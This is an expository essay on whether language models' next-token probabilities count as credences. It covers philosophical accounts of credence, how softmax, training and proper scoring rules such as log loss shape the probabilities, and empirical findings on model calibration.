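# Whether a language model's next-token probabilities are its credences

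## Credences, token probabilities and the claim that they are the same

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Researchers who evaluate language models often read the model's probabilities as its credences. This reading has some appeal because both are numbers between 0 and 1, and developers train language models to make their probabilities fit real text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, collected examples of the practice and found its theoretical basis unclear.

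Suppose, to adapt an example of theirs, that someone enters the text "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. David Fincher did direct the film. Is the model 70% sure that he did? A person guessing the next word could also arrive at 0.7, either because she was unsure who made the film or because she was quite sure but expected three writers in ten to put "Yeah", "He did" or a joke instead. Whether the number is a credence, and in what, depends on what credences are and on how the model produced it.

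### Accounts of credence

Two founders of the modern theory, Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and de Finetti (1937) in *La prévision*, tied degrees of belief to betting. *Probabilism*, a chapter of course notes by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains the arithmetic with a bet on rain, and the same arithmetic applies to the film. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if Fincher directed Fight Club and nothing otherwise. For someone with credence x, the expected payoff is x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0, which is £x. A person with a credence of 0.7 should therefore pay up to 70p for the ticket. The highest price she will pay reveals her credence, provided that she values money in proportion to its amount and neither likes nor dislikes gambling itself. Someone who holds this account would offer a model bets at many prices and look for a consistent price above which it stops buying.

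What the founders thought lay behind the betting is less clear. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, notes that they are traditionally said to have treated credences as mere theoretical posits. He doubts this, suggesting that they may have believed in a real mental state and wanted to describe it through behaviour. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with one on which it is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

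The statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach from bets to choices of every kind. He treated an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. For example, carrying an umbrella leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it does not. As Keeling and Street summarise his theorem, an agent whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms behaves exactly as if it were maximising expected utility, with a unique credence function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. The axioms include transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which is roughly that if you would prefer one act to another whether or not some event happens, you should also prefer it when you do not know whether the event will happen. Savage constructs credences from preferences, so nothing inside the agent needs to correspond to them. A follower of Savage would ask whether a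 model's choices are consistent enough for the theorem to apply, and could ignore the network's internals.

Mentalists, by contrast, take credences to be real psychological states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean credences in this sense. Those researchers collect confidence reports and repeated answers, which are poorly suited to Savage's theorem. They also hope to learn how the model processes a question, and a construct with no causal role could not help them do that. A mentalist would look for an internal state that carries a degree of confidence in the proposition about Fincher and helps produce the model's answers. Keeling and Street think such states plausibly exist in language models, but they find the evidence inconclusive.

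All these accounts leave room for the traditional idea that the degree belongs to the attitude, so that two people can both believe that it will rain, one strongly and the other weakly. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, put the degree in the content. They hold that belief itself has no degrees and that the confident person believes that rain is highly probable. They mean evidential probability, the support that a body of evidence gives to a proposition. This can differ from objective chance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether a second toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. Once the first coin has landed, the objective chance of heads on the second toss is 0 or 1, but the evidential probability is ½ for a person who knows only the set-up. Someone who accepts this account would look in a model for a belief with a probability in its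 content, such as the belief that it is 70% likely that Fincher directed Fight Club.

The proposal that credences are beliefs about evidential probability has well-known difficulties. Lennertz discusses a case in which a mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true, and Amy cannot tell whether it is. She knows that her evidence supports delivery either completely or not at all. A credence somewhere in the middle still seems reasonable, but it cannot be the belief that the evidential probability is in the middle, because she knows that it isn't. Lennertz defends the proposal by distinguishing belief from acceptance. Amy can accept a middling probability as a guide to action without committing herself to its truth.

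*Are credences beliefs about probability?* (Schwarz, 2026) raises a more general objection. We can make sense of a person who takes bets on a proposition and declares herself confident of it while judging that her evidence gives it little support. If "credence" meant belief about evidential probability, that description would be unintelligible. The founders of the theory disagreed about how credence and evidential support are related. Rudolf Carnap thought that credence should ideally match evidential support. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage did not, and de Finetti, as Berkovitz recounts, held that no objective interpretation of probability made sense. Schwarz is willing to grant a repaired translation between "her credence is 0.7" and "she believes that the probability is 0.7", but suspects that we can explain the second phrase only by means of the first. He adds that the scale from 0 to 1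 is a convention, and that one could use 0 to 100 or logarithms instead. On the approach he favours, the numbers represent being more confident of one thing than of another, which he would tie to dispositions to act.

A language model's output probabilities may not be credences, since a network can output numbers between 0 and 1 that don't measure anyone's confidence. If the degree of confidence belongs to the attitude of believing, an output probability could in principle be that degree. A written sentence such as "I am 70% sure" seems a more promising place to look if the degree belongs to the content of the belief. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) takes the traditional view that it belongs to the attitude. On this view, believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France means believing it very strongly, which differs from believing that there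 is a 99% chance of it.

### How a model produces its probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, then revises these lists layer by layer, so that they come to reflect how the tokens relate to one another. From the last layer it computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

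pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T)

Here xₖ is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive and preserves the tokens' ranking, and the division makes the results add up to 1. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. For example, it might append "David" to "Who directed Fight Club?", and then "Fincher". The probability of this two-token answer is the probability of "David" multiplied by the probability of "Fincher" after "David".

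Temperature is a setting that the user can often choose, and it changes the probabilities without changing the network. Suppose the model puts 0.7 on "Yes" and 0.3 on "No" at T = 1. The probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.84 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.60 at T = 2. If the model has a credence about Fincher, it can hardly depend on a setting chosen after training. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the one non-arbitrary choice, because the training process adjusted the network's predictions at that setting. Using it removes the distortion, but they add that this does not yet give a reason to take the resulting probability for a credence.

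### How training shapes the probabilities

Developers train most current models in stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to reduce log loss, a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This produces a base model, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes as continuing text plausibly but not reliably following instructions or holding a conversation. After the question about Fincher, a base model might well produce another quiz question.

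All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers still use log loss but train the model on example requests paired with good responses. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that this changes the distribution the model learns to match, because people compiled the responses to be helpful, and they need not resemble text on the internet.

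Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) drops the goal of matching texts. People rate or rank the model's responses, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Wagner and Abend stress that this score, the reward, applies to a single response and never to a distribution over responses. The reward would be highest if the model put all its probability on the best-scoring response, but developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution.

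Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check where RLHF uses a model of human ratings. Its tasks have answers that a program can test, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. Developers use RLVR mainly to train models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

### Calibration

Researchers can check a model's probabilities against the facts without deciding whether they are credences. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

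Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two are right, so the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.15. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would have been zero, because six of the ten are right, but its confidence would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

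Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so nobody can test the single 0.7 about Fincher for calibration. Calibration is also not enough for belief. Keeling and Street cite a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

### Three versions of the claim

People who call a model's probabilities its credences may have any of these claims in mind:

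1. The text claim: the probabilities are credences about which token comes next.
2. The world claim: the probabilities are credences about the world, or fix such credences by some rule.
3. The evidence claim: the probabilities are only evidence of credences, which the model holds in some other form.

On the text claim, the model in the example is 70% confident that "Yes" follows the question. This fits closely with what pretraining does, but it is still a substantial claim. A table of word frequencies also gives probabilities for the next word, and nobody thinks the table has degrees of belief. The text claim also leaves open what else the network may believe. Millière and Buckner argue that pretraining a model to predict tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all it does, and they call the mistaken inference the "redescription fallacy".

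The world claim treats the 0.7 as a credence about Fincher himself. It needs a bridge principle, a rule specifying which credence in a proposition a given set of token probabilities amounts to. Hofweber and colleagues defend a rule based on how probable the model makes assent compared with dissent, while Keeling and Street find fault with every rule they consider. Betz and Richardson made an early case for degrees of belief in language models in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. They experimented with versions of T5, a 2020 model, that were pretrained on synthetic texts, and argued that suitably trained models hold probabilistically coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. The step from text to world is hard because token probabilities can change when the model's stored information about the world does not. If the question about Fincher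 appears in a story whose characters all insist that Quentin Tarantino made the film, "No" may become the likely next word without any change in what the network has stored about Fincher.

The evidence claim is weaker. A person's hesitation before answering is evidence of doubt without being the doubt itself, and token probabilities could be related to credences in the same way. The evidence claim is therefore compatible with some findings that are a problem for the world claim. Keeling and Street observe that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". A defender of the world claim has to explain which number is the credence, or how to combine them. A defender of the evidence claim can treat both numbers as imperfect measurements of a separate credence, but then has to give a reason to think that they track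 it. Keeling and Street regard it as a distinct possibility that models have credences and that current methods of measuring them generally give false results.

Some of the three claims could therefore be true and others false, and which are true could differ between base and post-trained models. The text claim is most natural for a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such a model does not generally have beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. They reason that a belief is defective merely because it is false, whereas a base model's internal states can be false and still serve their function of helping to predict text. They allow that training for truthfulness, for instance through RLHF, could make truth part of that function, so a post-trained model might have beliefs. But RLHF also changes the probabilities. After RLHF,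 a 0.7 on "Yes" partly reflects which answers earned high scores, so we can no longer read it as an estimate of how often "Yes" follows that question in a body of text.

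## Why log loss rewards true probabilities, and what that proves

The main support for the text claim is that developers pretrain language models using log loss, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. Economists and statisticians use such rules to get people to state their real degrees of belief. The argument is that if pretraining drives a model towards the lowest possible log loss, the model's probabilities are its credences. The mathematics behind this argument is sound, but the conclusion about credences also needs a premise from outside the mathematics.

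### The proof

Suppose that in a large body of text "Yes" follows the question about Fincher 70% of the time, and something else follows the other 30%. A forecaster has to put a probability q on "Yes". Her loss is −ln q if "Yes" comes next and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, so her expected loss is

0.7 × (−ln q) + 0.3 × (−ln(1 − q)).

If she states 0.7, her expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3567 + 0.3 × 1.2040 = 0.611. If she states 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.1054 + 0.3 × 2.3026 = 0.765. Stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers her loss by about 0.25 when "Yes" appears but raises it by about 1.10 when it does not, and "Yes" is not common enough to make up the difference.

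The general case takes only a few lines. Let pᵢ be the probability that token i comes next and qᵢ the probability that the forecaster states for it. Her expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The term −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It doesn't depend on q, so the forecaster cannot reduce it. The term Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which is her extra loss from stating q when the probabilities are p.

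To show that this extra loss is never negative, we can use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting qᵢ/pᵢ in place of x and summing over the tokens that have some chance of appearing gives

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if qᵢ = pᵢ for every token. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at q = p, which makes log loss strictly proper. In the Fincher example, the entropy is 0.611, and stating 0.9 adds a divergence of 0.154.

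The result also holds for whole texts. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that this total is lowest only when the model's next-token probabilities match those of the data in every context.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. The table compares log loss with three alternatives, again assuming that "Yes" has a true probability of 0.7. Quadratic loss, also called the Brier score, is (1 − q)² if "Yes" appears and q² if it does not. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. The zero-one score is 1 if the outcome she thought more likely happened, 0 if it did not, and 0.5 if she thought both equally likely.

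| Stated probability of "Yes" | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected quadratic loss (lower is better) | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected zero-one score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The forecaster maximizes her expected linear score by claiming certainty, because that score is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because reporting 0.7 gives her the highest expected score, but so does reporting 0.51 or 1.

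The linear score matters for language models because it equals the chance of a correct answer when a program samples the answer from the model's probabilities. Wagner and Abend give the example of a biased coin. A model predicts the coin most accurately by putting all its probability on the more likely side, and matching the coin's real bias would make its predictions less accurate. Training a model to give right answers therefore differs from training it to give right probabilities.

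The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in a 1952 paper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery 2005) traces the general idea of a proper score at least as far back as that paper. Savage, whose theorem derives credences from preferences, wrote a classic paper on proper scores, published in 1971. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono 2006), a Japanese commentary on Savage's paper, describes that paper's subject as rules for extracting an individual's opinion as precisely as possible.

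A theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to John McCarthy and Savage shows how to construct every such rule. For a question with two answers, the theorem uses a curve whose height at each p is the expected score of a forecaster who has probability p and states it. If she states q instead, her expected score is the height at p of the curve's tangent at q. The rule is strictly proper when the curve is strictly convex, which means that it bends upwards everywhere and lies above each tangent except where they touch. Misreporting therefore always lowers her expected score. With log loss turned into a score by reversing its sign, a forecaster whose probability is 0.7 has an expected score of −0.611 if she states 0.7 and −0.765 if she states 0.9.

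Any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule, so log loss is one of infinitely many. Log loss is distinctive because it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery cite a proof by José Bernardo that, for forecasts given as probability densities and under certain regularity conditions, every proper rule with this feature is essentially logarithmic.

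### The argument from scoring to credence

With the theorem in hand, one can argue for the text claim as follows:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights until its next-token probabilities earn close to the lowest possible expected log loss.
2. Log loss is strictly proper: the expected loss is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal p, the probabilities that define the expectation.
3. In pretraining, p consists of the model's own credences about the next token.
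4. Therefore, a pretrained model's next-token probabilities are close to its credences about the next token.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that researchers can partly test by measuring calibration. Premise 2 is the theorem. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because "true probabilities" can mean either how often things happen or the probabilities a forecaster truly believes. Gneiting and Raftery use the second meaning in their definition, which says that a strictly proper rule encourages a forecaster "to quote her true belief". The proof works for both meanings because it requires only that p be a probability distribution. Whether premise 3 holds depends on which process the theorem describes.

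### Scoring an agent who already has credences

One such process is elicitation, in which someone who already has credences chooses what to report. According to *Dual Scoring*, economists suppose that an agent has a probability for each possible state of the world and offer her a menu of payoffs, with one item for each probability she might state. Suppose an experimenter pays £1 minus the quadratic loss. Stating 0.7 selects the item that pays 91p if Fincher directed the film and 51p if he did not. Stating 0.9 selects the one that pays 99p or 19p. If her credence is 0.7, she expects 79p from the first item and 75p from the second, so she states 0.7.

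Premise 3 is true in this case by assumption. The agent computes her expected payoff with her own credences, whatever the facts about Fincher are. The experimenter can infer her credence, which he could not otherwise observe, by working out which credence made her choice the best one.

That reasoning also depends on what the agent wants and how she decides. *Dual Scoring* specifies that the agents in this tradition are rational and risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* deals with agents who distort probabilities when making decisions, and proposes a way to recover their beliefs once the distortion is known. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 in "Yes" and 0.3 in the alternative, but weights them 0.6 and 0.4 when she chooses among payoffs. Under a strictly proper rule, she will state 0.6 for "Yes" instead of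 her credence of 0.7.

The agent's goals can also hide her credences. Suppose someone has a credence of ½ in "Yes" but minds log loss 7/3 times as much when "Yes" appears as when it does not. She minimises her expected weighted loss by reporting 0.7, the same report an ordinary forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would give. Followers of Savage deal with this problem by looking at an agent's preferences over many acts, which together determine both her credences and her goals. A single kind of report under a single scoring rule provides far too little information to do that.

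People can give a language model a prompt that has the form of elicitation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) prints prompts that describe a patient and ask the model to write down the probability of some clinical fact. One version warns that the estimates "will be evaluated according to the Mean Squared Error (MSE) scoring rule" and explains how to calculate it. A model that had credences, understood the warning and aimed to score well could use the warning to decide which probability to write.

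Pretraining doesn't work this way. The network's input is ordinary text with no mention of a score. The training program calculates the loss after the network has produced its probabilities, and never includes it in the network's input. To apply the elicitation story, we would have to assume that the network already had credences about the next token and chose its outputs to score well according to them. But the argument was meant to establish whether the network has credences.

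### Adjusting weights to fit the data

Pretraining is better described as selection. It starts with a network whose random weights produce useless probabilities, and changes the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

A simplified case shows how this produces frequencies. Suppose the training text contains the Fincher question ten times, followed by "Yes" seven times and "No" three times, and the program can adjust the logit for "Yes" directly. Let q be the probability the model gives "Yes". With log loss and softmax at temperature 1, the program raises the logit for "Yes" in proportion to 1 − q when "Yes" comes next and lowers it in proportion to q when "No" comes next.

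If the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, the seven cases of "Yes" push the logit up by 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 units, and the three cases of "No" push it down by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 units, so the probability falls. At 0.7, the pushes are 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 units up and 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 units down, so they cancel and the probability settles. The same pushes occur in a real network, but they never balance this neatly because the program adjusts weights that affect predictions for countless texts at once.

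This calculation doesn't use a credence, because the 0.7 that defines the expected loss is the share of texts in which "Yes" follows the question. Training doesn't require anyone to want a good score either, because the program changes the weights regardless of what the network is like inside.

Statisticians have long used scoring rules to fit models, a use that Gneiting and Raftery call estimation and treat separately from elicitation. A statistician writes down a formula with adjustable parameters and picks the values that give the best average score on the data. With the logarithmic score, this is the standard method of maximum likelihood. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) describes language model training in the same terms, with the weights as the parameters.

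The simplest example is a formula for a coin toss whose only parameter is the probability of heads. If the coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, maximum likelihood sets the parameter to 0.7. The theorem about log loss fully applies, but the formula has no opinion about the coin, even if the person who fitted it does.

So premise 3 is false of pretraining, because p consists of frequencies in text. The remaining premises instead support the conclusion that a pretrained model's next-token probabilities are close to the frequencies with which tokens follow texts like its input. This gives people a good reason to use the probabilities as estimates, but it doesn't show that the network believes them.

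A low log loss does not show that a model's probabilities are its credences, since things without beliefs can also achieve a low loss. A table that records how often each token followed each passage in a body of text achieves the lowest possible loss on that text. A network could also have credences that differ from its outputs without increasing its loss. For example, its middle layers might hold a credence of 0.9 that "Yes" will come next, while its last layers always convert 0.9 into 0.7. The loss depends only on the 0.7, so gradient descent would not push the two numbers to match.

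Gradient descent might still in principle produce a network that forms credences about the next token and reports them to keep its loss low. Natural selection, after all, produced humans, whose choices among payoffs in an economist's experiment can reveal their credences. But to show that gradient descent has produced such a network, we would need evidence about how the network works, because a table of frequencies could achieve the same loss.

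### Credences by function

A defender of the text claim does better to accept that pretraining is selection than to insist on premise 3. She can then argue that selection gave the network its credences. On this view, gradient descent kept the internal state behind the 0.7 because it tracked how often "Yes" follows such questions. The state also responds to evidence. If the prompt begins with a quiz whose answers have all been "No", a good model will lower its probability for "Yes". If a state has the function of tracking how likely something is, and changes with the evidence, that may be enough to make it a credence, whether or not anyone chose to report it.

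Perception is a parallel case. Someone who sees a shape in the fog may be fairly confident that it is a dog, and more confident once it moves. Evolution shaped the visual system behind this confidence by favouring ancestors whose confidence was a good guide to what was there. Nobody elicited the confidence with a scoring rule, but its purely causal history doesn't make us doubt that the person really is confident.

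This reply works well against the table of frequencies, because the table has no entry for a passage that nobody has written before, whereas a network computes probabilities for new passages from their content. Hofweber and colleagues' view that training can give internal states a new standard of correctness can also support the reply. Their case against beliefs in base models, whose states need only fit the data, is weaker against the text claim, because a prediction about which token comes next is a prediction about the data.

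The reply may prove too much. Statisticians have also fitted weather-forecasting formulas by optimising proper scores. Such a formula takes today's measurements and gives a probability of rain tomorrow. They chose its parameters because these made its outputs track the weather, and its outputs respond to new evidence, including combinations of measurements that have never occurred before. Few people would say that a formula that outputs 70% is 70% confident of rain. The defender can either accept that the formula has a very thin sort of credence or add a condition that distinguishes it from the person in the fog.

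We might also require a credence to affect what its owner does next. The person's confidence that the shape is a dog affects whether she steps back, looks again or calls out to a friend. A next-token probability has much less influence, because only the token drawn goes back into the network. If the program draws "Yes", it appends the same "Yes" whether the probability was 0.7 or 0.99. As the network continues the text, it can use the internal activations from which it computed the probability, but it doesn't take the probability itself as an input. Those activations are therefore a more promising place to look for a credence than the probability.

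The appeal to function leaves the claim about text open and changes the role of the theorem. Strict propriety explains why pretraining favours states that track frequencies. But if a state is a credence because of its function, any other training method that produced the same tracking and responsiveness would give the resulting states an equal claim to be credences.

### The limits of the theorem

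Even as a claim about frequencies, the result holds only at the optimum. It identifies the probabilities that earn the lowest expected loss, and training stops short of them. If the expected loss on a yes-or-no question is within 0.02 of the minimum, Pinsker's inequality still puts the model's probability within 0.1 of the true one. But training reduces the average loss over a huge variety of texts, and a model can be badly wrong about a passage that comes up once in a million without visibly affecting the average. Developers also cannot calculate how far the loss is above the minimum, because they do not know the entropy of human writing. An average loss of 0.65 might come from a perfect model of rather unpredictable text or from a mediocre model of more predictable text.

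Strictly proper rules have the same optimum but penalise departures from it differently. A forecaster who gives a probability near 0 to something that then happens incurs a very large log loss, whereas her quadratic loss on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 1. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter in practice. They trained five language models to forecast real events, rewarding each with a different proper rule. All five would have made the same forecasts if they had reached the optimum, but they differed in their calibration, in how they used the probability scale and in the make-up of their errors. Their overall accuracy was more alike. The model trained with log loss had the lowest calibration error, and the one trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score. The experiment rewarded forecasts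 rather than using next-token training, but it shows that the shared incentive to state true probabilities leaves much about a model's forecasts undetermined.

The theorem also concerns only the distribution of texts that supplies p. Most long passages in the training texts occur only once, so a model gets the lowest loss on them by memorising them and giving a probability of 1 to whichever token followed. To give a sensible 0.7 for a question in a new setting, the model must generalise, and strict propriety does not explain how it does so. Gneiting and Raftery's guarantee for estimation, that the fitted parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows, assumes that some setting of the parameters is true. When a user types a prompt unlike anything in the training data, there may be no relevant frequency for the model to match.

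The theorem applies to whatever outcome the training program scores, which in pretraining is the next token. Developers can choose a different outcome. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives the log-loss formula for a model's confidence that its own answer is correct, a term that pretraining doesn't include. Expected loss under that formula is lowest when the confidence matches the probability of being correct.

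*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint, uses a simple example to show how far next-token probabilities can differ from credences. Two writers contribute equal shares of a body of text. One always asserts that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the other always denies it. Each has a characteristic style, and 70% of the passages in that style are theirs. A language model with the lowest possible log loss will give the assertion a probability of 0.7 after a passage in the first writer's style and 0.3 after a passage in the second's.

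Both numbers are exactly right as predictions of text. But if we treat them as credences about whether Fincher directed the film, a trader can make a guaranteed profit using tickets that pay £1 if he did. The trader sells one to the model for 70p after a prompt in the first style and buys one back for 30p after a prompt in the second. The tickets cancel out whoever directed the film, so the trader keeps 40p. More data or a larger network would not prevent this, because the model's predictions are already optimal. In experiments with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, Dragonevskiy found guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked from bets that combined different question formats or paired a claim with its negation.

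One might object that the model is reasoning correctly, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy agrees, and describes the defect as a mismatch between the training objective, which rewards simulating the text, and what people need from a deployed assistant. In the training data, a passage's style depends on its author. But a user asking about Fincher chooses the style herself, and her choice is not evidence about who directed the film.

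## How well calibrated pretrained models are

Real models do not reach the lowest possible log loss, but a model can be well calibrated even when its loss is far above the minimum. Experiments suggest that many pretrained models are well calibrated, at least when they answer without first writing out their reasoning.

### Calibration short of the optimum

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues show that a model is well calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss. An adjustment here is a rule that replaces each probability with another based only on the original probability, such as "whenever the model gives 0.7, use 0.6 instead".

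Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 on a thousand yes-or-no questions, and "Yes" is the right answer to 600 of them. Its average log loss on these questions is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would lower the loss to 0.673. Log loss is strictly proper, so among questions that receive the same probability, the average loss is lowest when that probability equals the actual frequency of "Yes". A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no replacement of this kind would lower its expected loss.

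Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for yes-or-no questions. They consider only gradual adjustments to the model's logits, and they use a smoothed relative of ECE that does not jump when an answer crosses the boundary between two groups. If c is this calibration error and g is the most that a gradual adjustment could reduce the log loss, then

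2c² ≤ g ≤ 4c.

In the example, c is 0.1 and g is about 0.023, just above the lower limit of 0.02. Any model whose loss cannot be reduced by more than 0.02 in this way has a calibration error of at most 0.1. Developers can check this by trying adjustments on text they kept out of training, but they cannot tell how far the loss is above its true minimum.

The result also explains why minimising a proper loss sometimes fails to produce calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The true probability of "Yes" is 0 on the left of a scale, ½ in the middle and 1 on the right. The best-fitting curve rises smoothly through the middle, so it gives probabilities above and below ½ to cases where the true probability is ½. Replacing those outputs with ½ would reduce the loss, but logistic regression cannot do this because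 the curve would no longer be S-shaped.

A deep network is more flexible and could make a simple adjustment with a few extra layers, or perhaps with small changes to its existing layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that gradient descent usually finds such easy improvements by the end of training, though they call this conjecture "informal and speculative". The conjecture fits the history of image classifiers. Developers trained an earlier generation on small datasets until the classifiers fitted the training images almost perfectly, and many were badly overconfident on new images. Developers of language models, by contrast, use so much text that lowering the loss on it also lowers the loss on new text.

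### Multiple-choice questions

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that T5 and similar models were not well calibrated on question answering, even where they answered accurately. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported much better calibration in larger models.

Researchers tested pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. For a question about who directed a film, the options might be (A) Quentin Tarantino, (B) David Fincher and (C) Ridley Scott. The tests included all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.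 The largest models were well calibrated on most of these tests. They were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to prompt answers based on common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

Calibration depended heavily on the format. With lettered options, each answer is a single token, so the model does not divide its probability between "Fincher" and "David Fincher". Calibration was worse with BIG-Bench's own format, which does not letter the options. It was also much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave that option too little probability, and twenty solved examples did not remove the bias.

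Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model only has to compare the listed answers to choose among them, but has to judge each one on its own when "none of the above" is an option. They therefore also showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This result gives the world claim some support, because a credence that Fincher directed the film should not require comparing him with Tarantino and Scott. However, the failure with "none of the above" suggests that good calibration in one format may not carry over to another.

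### Calibration over the meanings of answers

Most questions have no lettered options. If a model is asked who directed *Fight Club*, it may write "Fincher", "David Fincher" or "The director was David Fincher", and the probability of any one of these strings is lower than the probability that the model will name Fincher. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues therefore group answers that mean the same thing in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They draw 50 answers from the model at temperature 1 and sort them by meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching is not enough. If 35 of the 50 answers name Fincher, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, on questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers, that group is right 70% of the time.

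Pretraining scores tokens, not meanings, so it isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and his colleagues extend the argument behind the 2023 result in three steps. First, they prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when adjusting the probability of its most common answer, in all its wordings, according to its confidence cannot reduce its log loss. Second, they assume that pretraining makes any such adjustment that would reduce the loss and that the network can easily learn. Third, they argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the network can work out, before it starts to answer, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They have proved only weaker versions of the second and third steps.

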